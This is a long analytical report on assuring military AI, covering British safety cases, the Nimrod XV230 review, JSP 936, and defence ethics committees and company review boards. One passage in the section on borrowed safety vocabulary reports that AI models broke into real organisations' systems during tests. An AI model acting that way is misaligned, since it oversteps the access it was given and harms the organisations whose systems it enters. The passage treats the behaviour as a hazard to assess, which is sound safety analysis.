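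Even a project that ignored the tenets would not necessarily be breaking a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, which does not have the force of a department instruction. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also changed the definition of responsible AI to include its demand for models without suppliers' usage limits. A project could meet that demand and still have no plan for monitoring.

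Until August 2025, the head of the office above the division reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The office now comes under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose main job is to develop new technology. Staff told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during the restructuring.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and give the council a charter specifying its members' duties and how often it must meet. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22. It did not reply when NPR asked for a timeline.

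## Safety cases and independent safety assessors

Military testers find out how a system performs, but British safety engineers also want a safety case, which is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that the system is safe enough. Whoever runs a dangerous system has to make this case, and an independent assessor looks for flaws in it. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance for organisations that operate British military aircraft, defines a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

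Until 1974, British workplace safety law consisted mostly of detailed rules written in response to accidents. Officials could not write rules as fast as technology changed, so Parliament set general goals and left companies to show how they met them. Safety cases spread through high-risk industries and became mandatory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The same approach suits military AI because nobody has a tested set of rules for it yet.

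### A safety case for a vehicle detector

Suppose the British Army buys a program that draws a box around each military vehicle it finds in drone video. An analyst checks every box and either rejects it or passes it to a targeting team. The program does not propose strikes, so it is simpler than the invented supplier's targeting assistant, but a wrong box could still get a farmer killed.

The safety case starts with a claim that specifies the use, the conditions and how much harm somebody has agreed to accept. Here the claim might be that no more than one in 10,000 civilian vehicles filmed by the drone will reach the targeting team labelled as military. The argument relies on two barriers. The program wrongly marks at most one civilian vehicle in 100 as military, and the analysts wrongly confirm at most one in 100 of those. Out of 10,000 civilian vehicles, the program would mark at most 100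 and the analysts would pass on at most one.

| Part of the case | For the vehicle detector | What an assessor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most one civilian vehicle in 10,000 reaches the targeting team | Who accepted that rate? |
| Argument | Two barriers, each of which fails at most one time in 100 | Do the vehicles that fool the program also fool the analysts? |
| Evidence on the program | It boxed 35 of 5,000 civilian vehicles in tests, so the true rate is probably below 1 per cent | Where and when did the Army film them? |
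| Evidence on the analysts | They confirmed none of 300 wrong boxes in an exercise, so the true rate is probably below 1 per cent | Were they as tired and hurried as they would be in war? |
| Assumptions | Daylight, farmland, the same camera, version 2.0, and an analyst who checks every box | Who would notice if one of these stopped being true? |

A full safety case would also cover enemy vehicles the program misses, since analysts who rely on its boxes may stop watching the rest of the picture.

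The assessor might begin with the multiplication, which works only if the analysts are equally good at catching every kind of error. A lorry loaded with long pipes can look like a rocket launcher to a person as well as to a program. If 40 of the 100 wrong boxes were of this sort, and analysts passed on a quarter of them, ten civilian vehicles in 10,000 would reach the targeting team instead of one. The exercise would not have revealed this if the Army had invented the 300 wrong boxes instead of using the program's real errors.

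Unrepresentative data would weaken the case further. If the Army filmed all 5,000 vehicles on one training area in June, the test would provide little evidence about performance in January. If the program wrongly boxed 4 per cent of civilian vehicles in snow, four in 10,000 would get past the analysts even if they did as well as claimed. Real combat footage should help. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes an August agreement that lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine. But an assessor would still ask how relevant footage of Ukrainian fields is to a desert.

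Operators who trust the output too readily could do more damage than snow. Analysts who see 300 wrong boxes in an exercise soon learn to expect them. After a month of mostly correct boxes, the same analysts might confirm 30 of every 100 wrong ones, so that 30 civilian vehicles in 10,000 would be wrongly confirmed. The assessor could measure this by planting occasional errors in ordinary work over several months. The US strike on an Iranian school may be a real example. Cole and Wilkinson cite reports that an algorithm identified the target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and that human oversight failed to catch the error.

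The Army could also invalidate the safety case after approval by retraining the program, fitting a new camera or changing how it uses the equipment. For example, a commander short of staff might let the program's most confident boxes go straight to the targeting team at night. The software would still match the tested version exactly, but one of the two barriers would be gone. Somebody therefore has to monitor the case's assumptions as well as the software, and tell the assessor when an assumption no longer holds.

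### The independent safety auditor

In British defence, the independent safety auditor asks these questions. The IET, an engineering institution, explains "independent" as able to give an expert opinion without being vulnerable to commercial, project or other pressure, and notes that guidance recommends choosing someone from a separate organisation. The auditor gives an opinion to the people who have to accept the risk, but does not write the safety case or approve the system.

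Under older IET guidance, the auditor may examine the safety records of every party to a project, but has no right of access to other companies unless the contract specifies it. If the vehicle detector's supplier had built it on another firm's image model, the Army would have to negotiate access to that firm before the audit began.

Projects do not always need an auditor. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 520 Chapter 14* (2019), which covers munitions, "strongly recommended" that leaders of large or high-risk projects consider appointing one. The ministry's *JSP 815 Annex H* (2026) asks for safety auditors to be independent of the activity they audit "whenever possible", but free of bias in all circumstances.

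The project team may also be the auditor's client. The Ministry of Defence's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Auditor Services* (2016) explains how to choose an auditor, set the scope of the work and judge the results. An auditor whom the project team hires and pays lacks financial independence and may lack managerial independence.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the executive summary of Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* of October 2009, concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. Design decisions in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger, many years before three organisations set out to list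 everything that could destroy the aircraft.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's own Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

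BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct, H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

The project team had given the job to a relatively junior person without enough supervision. The team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and it never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. After accepting the company's work, it dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". A hot air duct on another Nimrod had ruptured in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a warning.

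QinetiQ never established what its role was. It sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' home base, where crews and engineers knew the aircraft best, was aware that the safety case existed.

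### Why independence did not produce scrutiny

QinetiQ was a separate company with the expertise to find the problem. Somebody there could have counted the open hazards in an afternoon, but nobody had made it clear that this was QinetiQ's job. The project team could therefore treat QinetiQ's presence as a check, even if QinetiQ thought it was only giving advice. The buyer of an AI system could avoid this confusion by writing down what the assessor must read and rerun before signing.

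The three organisations also started from the same belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave describes this assumption as widespread, and it turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. An assessor from another company can share such an assumption as easily as an employee can. Assessors could similarly assume that a language model is safe because hundreds of millions of people already use it, but drafting emails safely is no evidence that it can sort intercepted messages safely.

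Auditors can also thoroughly examine the wrong question. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases tended to examine the process and not the substance, and pointed out that a public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard the same complaint years earlier. Such an auditor would confirm that the Army held a hazard meeting, recorded the minutes and filed the vehicle detector's test report, but might never ask whether results from 5,000 vehicles filmed in June indicate how the detector would perform in winter.

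Finally, assessors often find it easier to agree than to object. An adviser who refuses to sign at the last meeting of a four-year project upsets everyone there. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant", and recommended changes to the relationships between the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ. To check that an assessor is doing more than agreeing, a buyer could ask for a list of the assessor's objections and what happened to each one, since having none after four years means either that the work was exceptionally good or that nobody examined it.

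### What changed after Nimrod

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but bring them in-house, shorten them and give front-line crews and engineers a major part in writing them. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because people who set out to show that something is safe tend to find that it is. The ministry's buying organisation, Defence Equipment & Support, says the creation of an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, was one of the most significant results of his review.

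The new name did not catch on, and some of the old faults persisted. The Military Aviation Authority later found that people still had a poor understanding of how to develop a robust safety case, especially when buying new equipment. Too often, a case was only a collection of evidence, with no argument linking it to a claim. After a study it had commissioned reported in 2016, the regulator rewrote its rules around a single argument that covers training, people and procedures as well as the aircraft.

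These reforms might not help with the vehicle detector. The aviation regulator covers aircraft, including remotely piloted ones, and the ground systems vital to their safe operation. A drone can fly safely while software on the ground misidentifies a tractor as a tank, so the detector would probably fall outside the regulator's main concern. The ministry has a separate policy for AI.

### What JSP 936 requires

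The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, applies to AI throughout British defence, from target recognition to personnel software, but exempts low-risk office tools. Project teams must assess the ethical risks at the start and again after any change that could alter them. The resulting rating combines the severity and likelihood of harm, and determines who must approve the project.

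| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A committee for the whole of defence, such as the one that approves large investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

The rating method has a weakness, because teams rate the risk that would remain if all the safeguards were in place and "working as intended". The vehicle detector might be a severe risk without its analysts. If the team assumes that the analysts catch 99 wrong boxes in 100, it might rate the risk as moderate, and the Army could approve the project itself. Senior officials would then never see the case, although the assumption about the analysts is what an independent assessor would most want to challenge. The directive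 singles out AI used in weapons for special attention, but whether such a project goes to the ministry's central AI policy unit still depends on the level of risk.

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that its AI projects have suitable assurance. The organisation's board sends the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. If a system is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, the organisation must stop using or developing it until it can manage the risk.

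The Ministry of Defence also requires evidence on several of the detector's weak points:

- Data: teams must keep separate data for training, testing and verification. They should, where possible, collect the verification data separately too, because three slices of one June dataset would all lack snow.
- Conditions: tests must cover the full range of conditions in which the system will work, including realistic unusual cases, and must show that it behaves safely outside that range.
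- Operators: designers must involve users in development and testing, and analyse which tasks belong to people and which to the machine.
- Changes: after an update, teams must test old abilities as well as new ones, since a program that learns to recognise a new vehicle can get worse at recognising others. They must also monitor performance in use.

AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standard of confidence. If a supplier can't provide enough evidence, the ministry may have to produce its own. If the remaining uncertainty is too great, the ministry must not use AI for the task.

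The requirements for independence are weaker. Under JSP 936, large or risky projects "should" have an independent way to check their ethics work, but the ministry uses "should" to mean good practice rather than an obligation. JSP 936 refers safety-related projects to the ministry's existing safety standards but does not itself require an independent safety auditor. A team could therefore comply with it and still have only colleagues review its safety case.

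### How far the ministry has got

When the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, it described the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools needed to follow it did not exist yet. About a year later, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's summary of the first yearly statements, reported that the work was at "a formative stage". Seventeen organisations had nominated a responsible officer, and more than half had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. A minority said they were not using AI yet.

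All the statements mentioned a shortage of qualified people, which the ministry called the most significant challenge. Organisations also needed more consistent contract terms and more experts to check suppliers' work. Turning the policy into practical guidance for particular systems was still "an ongoing task". The ministry nevertheless concluded that the amount of governance matched the amount of AI activity. That may be true of committees and procedures, but it seems unlikely to be true of checking suppliers' work if every organisation was short of people qualified to do it.

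The officers make sure that somebody has a process for testing and certifying systems, but they do not test or certify systems themselves. An annual statement from them is therefore about processes, the kind of assurance that Haddon-Cave criticised. The Ministry of Defence gave no figures for how many AI systems its organisations use, how many fall under each risk rating, how many went to a minister or how many were stopped. It relied on what the organisations reported about themselves, and an outsider cannot tell from the published summary whether any project has followed the directive in full.

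Critics returned to this gap in October 2026. Cole and Wilkinson called for mandatory testing and for transparency about implementation. JSP 936 already formally requires a good deal of testing, so transparency is the more important demand, because without it nobody outside the ministry can find out whether the tests happened. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, also raised concerns about secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. The ministry could answer part of this criticism by publishing how many systems are at each risk rating and how many had an independent safety auditor.

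The need is growing as the ministry buys more AI. In January 2026 it gave 26 companies four-year contracts to develop decision-support tools for Asgard, its programme for faster targeting (Computer Weekly, *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*). One of them, QinetiQ, may do excellent work as both developer and assessor, but each firm that builds these tools leaves one fewer that can assess them without a conflict of interest.

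The government has also set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which reports directly to the head of the armed forces. Its first projects include AI systems that process intelligence and help to plan operations. According to the announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the taskforce has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". The announcement does not specify whether JSP 936 is one of those controls. If it is, some of the most consequential projects could skip the risk ratings and sign-offs.

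### Borrowed words

Developers of large language models now write safety cases too. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the AI industry has adopted the terms of safety engineering and stripped them of their meaning. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. They worry that a military official who reads "safety case" or "red-teaming" in a supplier's document will assume the supplier has met the standards those words used to imply.

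After the Second World War, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr helped develop methods for measuring the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should calculate the risks, and elected representatives and regulators should decide which ones to accept. Engineers then have a limit to design for. For example, a safeguard at the second of the four standard "safety integrity levels" may fail between once in every 1,000 and once in every 100 times it is needed. A traditional safety case shows that a particular system meets such a limit in a particular use.

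The safety target should come first, and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West find that AI developers have reversed this order. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, refers to a target "set based on a safety case". Other developers propose to argue that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability. Developers thus decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, including how many deaths. Even an audit at the highest AI Assurance Level would not determine how much risk the public accepts.

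Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, the term meant staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation could detect it and respond. AI companies mostly use it to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful. Khlaaf and Myers West consider this a poor substitute for tests based on a military system's requirements. They compare general AI benchmarks to trying to certify "generic" vehicles without knowing whether they will fly or drive.

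The criticism of the order seems right, and it applies to the claim in the vehicle detector's case. Engineers can show that one civilian vehicle in 10,000 gets through, but they have no special authority to decide that this rate is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West do not, however, identify a military system that officials approved because a developer's vocabulary misled them. Traditional safety engineering did not guarantee that safety terms kept their meaning either. The Nimrod had a traditional safety case, with numbered hazards and an independent adviser, but the people who used these terms had made them meaningless.

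Khlaaf and Myers West objected to safety claims about models that undermine safeguards, partly because those claims relied on hypothetical scenarios. Some of those scenarios have since become more concrete, as models from Anthropic and OpenAI have broken into real organisations' systems during tests. A safety case for a language model on a military network now has to treat this behaviour as a hazard, and traditional lists of component failures would not include it.

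### Can anyone specify a general-purpose model?

A developer could reply that the old methods depend on tracing each requirement to parts that can be tested, which is not possible with a general-purpose model. Engineers can turn a requirement that an aircraft stop on a wet runway into requirements for its brakes and tyres, then test each part. Nobody can trace the requirement "summarise this report without leaving out the ambush" to particular numbers inside a language model. The Ministry of Defence accepts that such tracing often fails with machine learning, and JSP 936 allows other evidence instead, such as tests across the expected conditions and a demonstration that the training method and data together meet the intention behind a requirement. On the developer's view, red-teaming is useful because it can reveal failures that nobody thought to put in the specification.

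The ministry also allows a team to argue that an AI system is no riskier than the person or technology it replaces. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They have a point, since ten copies of one program may all mistake the same model of ambulance for an armoured vehicle, an error that ten tired analysts would not all make. But a commander choosing between analysts with the program and analysts without it needs to know which choice would kill fewer civilians. The comparison should therefore be made, followed by a check for patterns in the program's errors that an enemy could exploit or that would put one group at particular risk.

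The developer's reply is convincing about the model but much less so about how the armed forces use it. A safety case has always been about a system in a particular use, and people can specify the use even when they can't specify the model. Suppose a headquarters uses a language model only to sort intercepted messages by urgency. The ministry can limit how many urgent messages the model may rank low, test it on old messages in the right languages, and require an officer to read a sample of those it ranks low. Red-teamers can look for messages that cause it to rank them wrongly. Their results would then be evidence for one part of an argument that the system stays within a limit set by the ministry.

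A safety case is much harder to write for a chat window in which any officer can ask anything. The ministry could limit the window to assessed uses and add more as evidence comes in. Or it could decide that open-ended use is worth the risk, as it may well be for drafting and translation. The supplier's general tests would still be informative, but the official who accepts the risk should record that no safety case covers open-ended use.

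## What ethics committees can and cannot verify

Someone other than the engineers has to decide how much harm is acceptable and whether a system's purpose is decent. Ministries and companies often ask an ethics committee to consider these questions. Some committees can block a project from starting, others only advise a ministry, and others review the products of the companies that set them up. A buyer told that an ethics committee reviewed a system needs to know which kind it was.

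| Body | Who picks the members | What they see | When | Can they stop a project? | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee (MODREC) | Its chair recruits people from outside the ministry | The full research plan | Before the research starts | Yes | An annual report |
| UK AI Ethics Advisory Panel | The ministry, by invitation | Draft policies, presentations, a few case studies | When officials call a meeting | No | Minutes, some with passages blacked out |
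| France's Defence Ethics Committee | The minister | Broad subjects, such as autonomy in weapons | When the minister asks for an opinion | No | Its opinions |
| Defense AI Review Body (proposed in 2026 for an AI company) | The company's chief scientist | Contracts and planned uses | Before signature, for the riskiest contracts | No | Yearly totals, for employees only |

### A committee that can refuse

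MODREC reviews experiments on people. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 536 Governance of Research Involving Human Participants* (2022) gives it the job of deciding what is acceptable, independently of the ministry. The rules cover research that the ministry funds or sponsors, or that involves its staff, including research on operations. The Health Research Authority's *Non-NHS Research Ethics Committees* describes MODREC's standards as compatible with those for civilian research.

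The members are experts and lay people from outside the ministry, supported by ministry advisers, according to Dstl's *MODREC guidance for suppliers*. Dstl is the ministry's own laboratory and houses the committee's secretariat. Members serve an initial term of five years, according to a recruitment notice from the Ministry of Defence (2023), and they need security clearance.

Researchers first send their plan to a scientific committee, because a badly designed experiment puts people at risk for nothing. Under the Ministry of Defence's *MODREC Application Template* (2026), applicants submit all the supporting documents and every investigator's CV. According to the Ministry's *Apply for ethical approval for MOD research involving humans*, the project's sponsor can let the research start only after MODREC has given a favourable opinion, and the researchers must send MODREC a summary of their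 results within a year of finishing.

The Army might want to run the exercise in which analysts check 300 wrong boxes from its vehicle detector. If the exercise counts as research, the analysts are participants and MODREC has to review it. Its members could ask whether a private can freely refuse when a colonel asks for volunteers, how long the shifts are, and who will see each analyst's score. The committee has advertised for Ministry of Defence human-factors experts, who would be well placed to judge whether the exercise could measure the mistakes tired people make.

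However, the farmer whose tractor the detector might mistake for a tank is not a participant. MODREC's approval would mean that the Army had treated its analysts properly, not that it should use the detector in a war. Ordinary use of the detector once it is in service is not research, so the committee has no part in it. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the ministry's independent ethics committee had approved its trial, and most readers would conclude far more from that than they should.

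Committees that can refuse approval can also be slow to decide. The Defence Research Network's *Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee*, a page of tips for academics, warns that approval from the committee (MODREC) can take up to a year and that MODREC is more used to engineering and medical research than to qualitative social science. A faster route exists for some projects, but a year is longer than many AI models stay in use. Qualitative research also matters here, because interviewing soldiers is one of the better ways to learn how people come to trust a machine.

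### Panels that advise a ministry

The UK's AI Ethics Advisory Panel has no such power. Under its terms of reference (Ministry of Defence, 2020), the Permanent Secretary, the ministry's top official, chairs the panel and decides whether a conflict of interest is serious enough to exclude a member. Members are expected to contribute about two hours a quarter. Outside members can talk about military AI in general, but can repeat only what the ministry has made public about the panel's discussions.

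The panel mostly sees policy documents. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford academic and panel member, told a House of Lords inquiry in 2023 that members had so far received drafts and commented on them. Taddeo's own comments were often about particular words. Taddeo said that the ministry took the feedback very seriously, but that the panel had not discussed autonomous weapons. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Taddeo wanted a separate panel "with a stick" that could veto or review operations. Taddeo also volunteered that Dstl pays for part of the research behind Taddeo's expertise.

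In October 2021 the ministry's panel discussed whether an independent board should carry out AI assurance, according to papers that the campaign group Drone Wars UK (2023) obtained under freedom of information law. JSP 936 later gave that responsibility to officers inside each defence organisation.

The Lords committee concluded in December 2023 that the ministry was less open than it claimed. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) records that the government accepted it had more to do and promised to publish the AI Ethics Advisory Panel's terms, membership and minutes. It has since published them, but blacked out passages in some older records, such as the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Readout and Actions* (2023). The Lords also wanted the panel to cover autonomous weapons, and the government replied that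 the existing terms already allowed this. The terms did allow it, but members can advise only on what officials bring to them or what they find time to raise themselves.

The Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel has had little meeting time. Its latest published minutes appear to be *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), which cover the meeting on 3 December 2025. This was the panel's eleventh meeting since March 2021, whereas a quarterly schedule would have produced about 20. It was also the first for nearly ten months, and it lasted 90 minutes. The Chief Scientific Adviser chaired it in place of the Director General for Transformation, and the ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair future meetings. Members discussed how to refresh the ministry's AI policy, heard a talk on software that helps to choose targets, and asked to meet more often.

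The Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel gave some good advice, including that the ministry should establish ways for an operator to disagree with the machine, which an assessor could turn into a test. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that at the previous meeting, in February 2025, someone pointed out that current benchmarks were not yet effective and that defence needed its own. The panel recognised that evidence was missing, but it has no staff to collect any. The closest it seems to have come to reviewing real systems was in September 2023, when it considered another government body's report on how three research projects had applied the ministry's ethical principles.

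The panel's members come from different sides of the argument. A list from the Ministry of Defence (2024) includes a senior engineer at BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms maker, and the minutes also record a director of Article 36, which campaigns against harm from weapons. Taddeo defended the mixture on the grounds that a panel on a contested subject should hear every legitimate interest, as long as the interests balance. That is reasonable for a panel that comments on principles. If it judged products, the BAE engineer would often have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. An official would also still chair it, whereas the civilian AI panel at the Government Digital Service (GDS) has an independent chair.

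France's Defence Ethics Committee is also advisory, but it publishes much more of its reasoning. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, created it in 2019. It explains the ethical problems that new technology creates, suggests options to the authorities, informs the public, and helps the forces stay superior without giving up their values. Its president, Bernard Pêcheur, told members of parliament in December 2025 that its purpose was not to punish misconduct. By then it had delivered seven opinions, all public, on subjects from enhanced soldiers to space, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025).

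The defence minister asked for the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, and for an earlier opinion on soldiers' digital equipment. At least one committee member also works for the ministry, as scientific director of its historical service, according to the committee's biographies. So the minister has a good deal of influence over who sits on the committee and what it considers.

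Publication nevertheless lets other people challenge the advice. Left-wing deputies had the text of the AI opinion, so they could complain in an Assemblée nationale amendment that it was ambiguous because it recommended "flexibility" in how far to automate systems. British critics usually have only an unattributed summary of a discussion. But neither country's advice can show that a particular targeting program works, and if a French supplier claimed to follow the AI opinion, somebody else would still need to confirm that claim.

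### Company boards and two that collapsed

Palantir supplies software that Western armed forces use for intelligence and targeting. Its *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023), made to the same inquiry, sets out principles that guide its engineering and deployments. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Courtney Bowman, Palantir's global director of privacy and civil liberties engineering, argued that new technologies have to be proven in near-live tests and that designers should work out when a person should step in.

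Engineers inside a company can see its designs early and change them, which outside advisers can rarely do. But because these engineers are employees, their review is a first-party check. To learn whether it works, an outsider would want to know which sales or features Bowman's team opposed and what Palantir did next.

Other companies have tried boards of outsiders. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external council to advise on hard cases under its AI principles, which at the time ruled out AI for weapons. Google chose the members and wanted a range of views. It included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the head of a drone company. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James, accusing her of hostility to transgender people and immigrants. One academic withdrew, and on 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had met,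 saying that it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

The dispute over Google's council was about who should be on it, and it arose before anyone could find out what the council would see or whether Google would listen to it. The employees reasonably argued that membership matters. But a company invites such disputes when it picks every member without consulting the people who will have to trust the result.

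The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted much longer and achieved more. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon accepted the advice. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop Taser drones for schools.

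Nine members resigned, saying that they had pleaded with Axon to hold back, that the company had exploited the tragedy, and that its plan involved constant surveillance but offered no realistic answer to mass shootings. Smith, who had already paused the project, replied that the drone was an idea and not a product, that he had wanted to start a public debate, and that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

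The board had already objected to a much more limited version of the idea, which weakens Smith's defence, although a company may reasonably announce an idea in order to hear objections. The episode gave outsiders better information than most successful reviews do. They learned what the board had considered, how it had voted and what the company did afterwards, mainly because the members were free to say so when they left.

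### The proposed Defense AI Review Body

In early 2026 Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to design a company board that would be harder to ignore. His *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* proposes two standards for any AI the company supplies to armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. A person must exercise appropriate control over each decision to attack a target, and nobody may use the AI to profile individuals from bulk data without existing, specific grounds to investigate them. A seven-member Defense AI Review Body would check contracts against these standards.

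The body would review contracts that might involve targeting or surveillance before they were signed. It would have ten working days, and could take ten more. Members would see the full terms and the planned use, and would have at least four full-time staff. The body could find a contract non-compliant but not block it. The chief scientist or the chief executive could still go ahead if they explained why in writing.

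The framework relies on making it embarrassing for a company's leaders to overrule the ethics committee. Each year the committee would tell the company's AI staff how many times leaders had overruled it. An employee could also ask about the status of the project they worked on. If leaders had overruled a finding about that project, the company could not require the employee to keep working on it. This right to refuse may be the strongest part of the design, because AI companies find good researchers hard to replace.

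Turner also gave the body one real veto, over removing the monitoring that detects violations. The company could still adjust a model's refusals for a customer through its normal review.

The body's independence is weaker than its power to cause embarrassment. The chief scientist would appoint all seven members, after consulting other executives, and could remove any of them by giving the others a written explanation. At least four would come from AI research and two from the teams that serve government customers. The remaining member could be, for instance, a lawyer or ethicist, but the framework describes the whole body as "senior staff", so at least six of the seven members, and possibly all of them, would be employees.

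Turner points out that five of the seven members would have no career stake in defence revenue, but they would still have a stake in the company, probably including shares. Those from AI research might also have built the model under review. The framework forbids managers from holding service on the body against anyone and reserves a fifth of members' working time for it. These promises help, but they may not fully reassure a researcher who has called the company's largest contract non-compliant.

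The ethics committee can bypass the executives only by sending a finding to a committee of the company's board of directors. Six of the ethics committee's seven members must vote to send up a finding about surveillance, so the two from the government teams could block it together. If both stood aside because the contract came from their own team, only five members would be left, and the rule, read literally, would be impossible to satisfy. A finding about targeting needs five votes, so in that case all five remaining members would have to agree. The directors would not have to act on any finding they received. Turner has since explained that this route was partly a bargaining chip, which the company could remove without damaging the rest.

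Secrecy would further limit the review. Only two or three members would have top secret clearance. They would read the classified details and give the others an unclassified summary, so most members would vote based on that summary. A majority could ask for a second cleared reader, including one from outside the company, and the yearly report would show how often secrecy had prevented a full review. These are sensible precautions, but the government could still control what the cleared readers saw.

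Outsiders would learn very little. The yearly report is for employees, and a company lawyer would sit in on every discussion so that the findings counted as confidential legal advice. The company could later waive that protection to show a court how careful it had been. This would let it try to reveal a favourable record and keep an unfavourable one private, although a judge might insist on seeing what it withheld.

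Turner wanted a body that Google's sales staff and lawyers might accept, not an ideal auditor. A group of outsiders with a veto would have had even less chance of approval. Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner wrote in Transformer that they never answered. A few weeks later, Google signed its Pentagon deal. Turner had also suggested that Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, head the body, but Dean did not champion it. This is one side's account, and Turner concedes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that readers cannot verify it.

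In August 2026 Dean left to found a company and Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Under Turner's succession rule, the chair Dean had chosen for the body would then have taken over the power to appoint its members. This would have made the body more independent of management than it had ever been, at least until a new chief scientist claimed the power back. The rule neither allows nor forbids this.

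### What a committee can find out

An ethics committee can ask whether anyone should use a system for a given purpose at all. Red-teamers could establish that the hypothetical targeting assistant almost never proposes a hospital as a target, and safety assessors could confirm that it works in snow. Neither would normally ask whether the brigade should use it to find individual fighters when they are at home with their families. The better the software worked, the more that question would matter. Answering it requires people who know about war, law and the places where the strikes would happen, and who are willing to displease the officers present.

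Committee members can also demand evidence before they give an opinion. They don't need to be statisticians to ask who checked the supplier's figure of 0.55 per cent, or to adjourn until someone outside the company has checked it. They can also record disagreement. Axon's advisers voted 8 to 4 against recommending the trial, and the company could see from the count that a third of them thought it was worth running, which a bare "not recommended" would have hidden.

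Ethics committees can't measure a system's failure rate by discussing it. If the supplier's test was bad, even a thoughtful committee will base its conclusion on a false picture of the system. It would be better to schedule the ethics review after an independent check of the testing, though the committee should also meet earlier, while engineers can still easily change the system's purpose.

An ethics committee also cannot confirm what happens on a secret network. If it approves the vehicle detector on condition that an analyst checks every box, and a commander later drops the check on night shifts, the committee will not know unless someone tells it. Security clearance would let members read a report of the change, but someone would still have to write it, and the person best placed to do so is the commander who broke the condition. A committee can insist on logs and an inspector to read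 them, but it cannot replace either.

### Are ethics committees decoration?

Critics of technology companies call it "ethics washing" when a committee exists mainly so that an organisation can say it has one. The charge has plenty of support in defence. The British panel's members have met for perhaps 20 hours in almost five years. Google dissolved its council before the council's first meeting, and Axon announced a larger version of a plan its ethics board had just voted against. At one meeting of the British panel, a member argued that principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK replied, convincingly, that ethical principles are pointless if they never obstruct anything.

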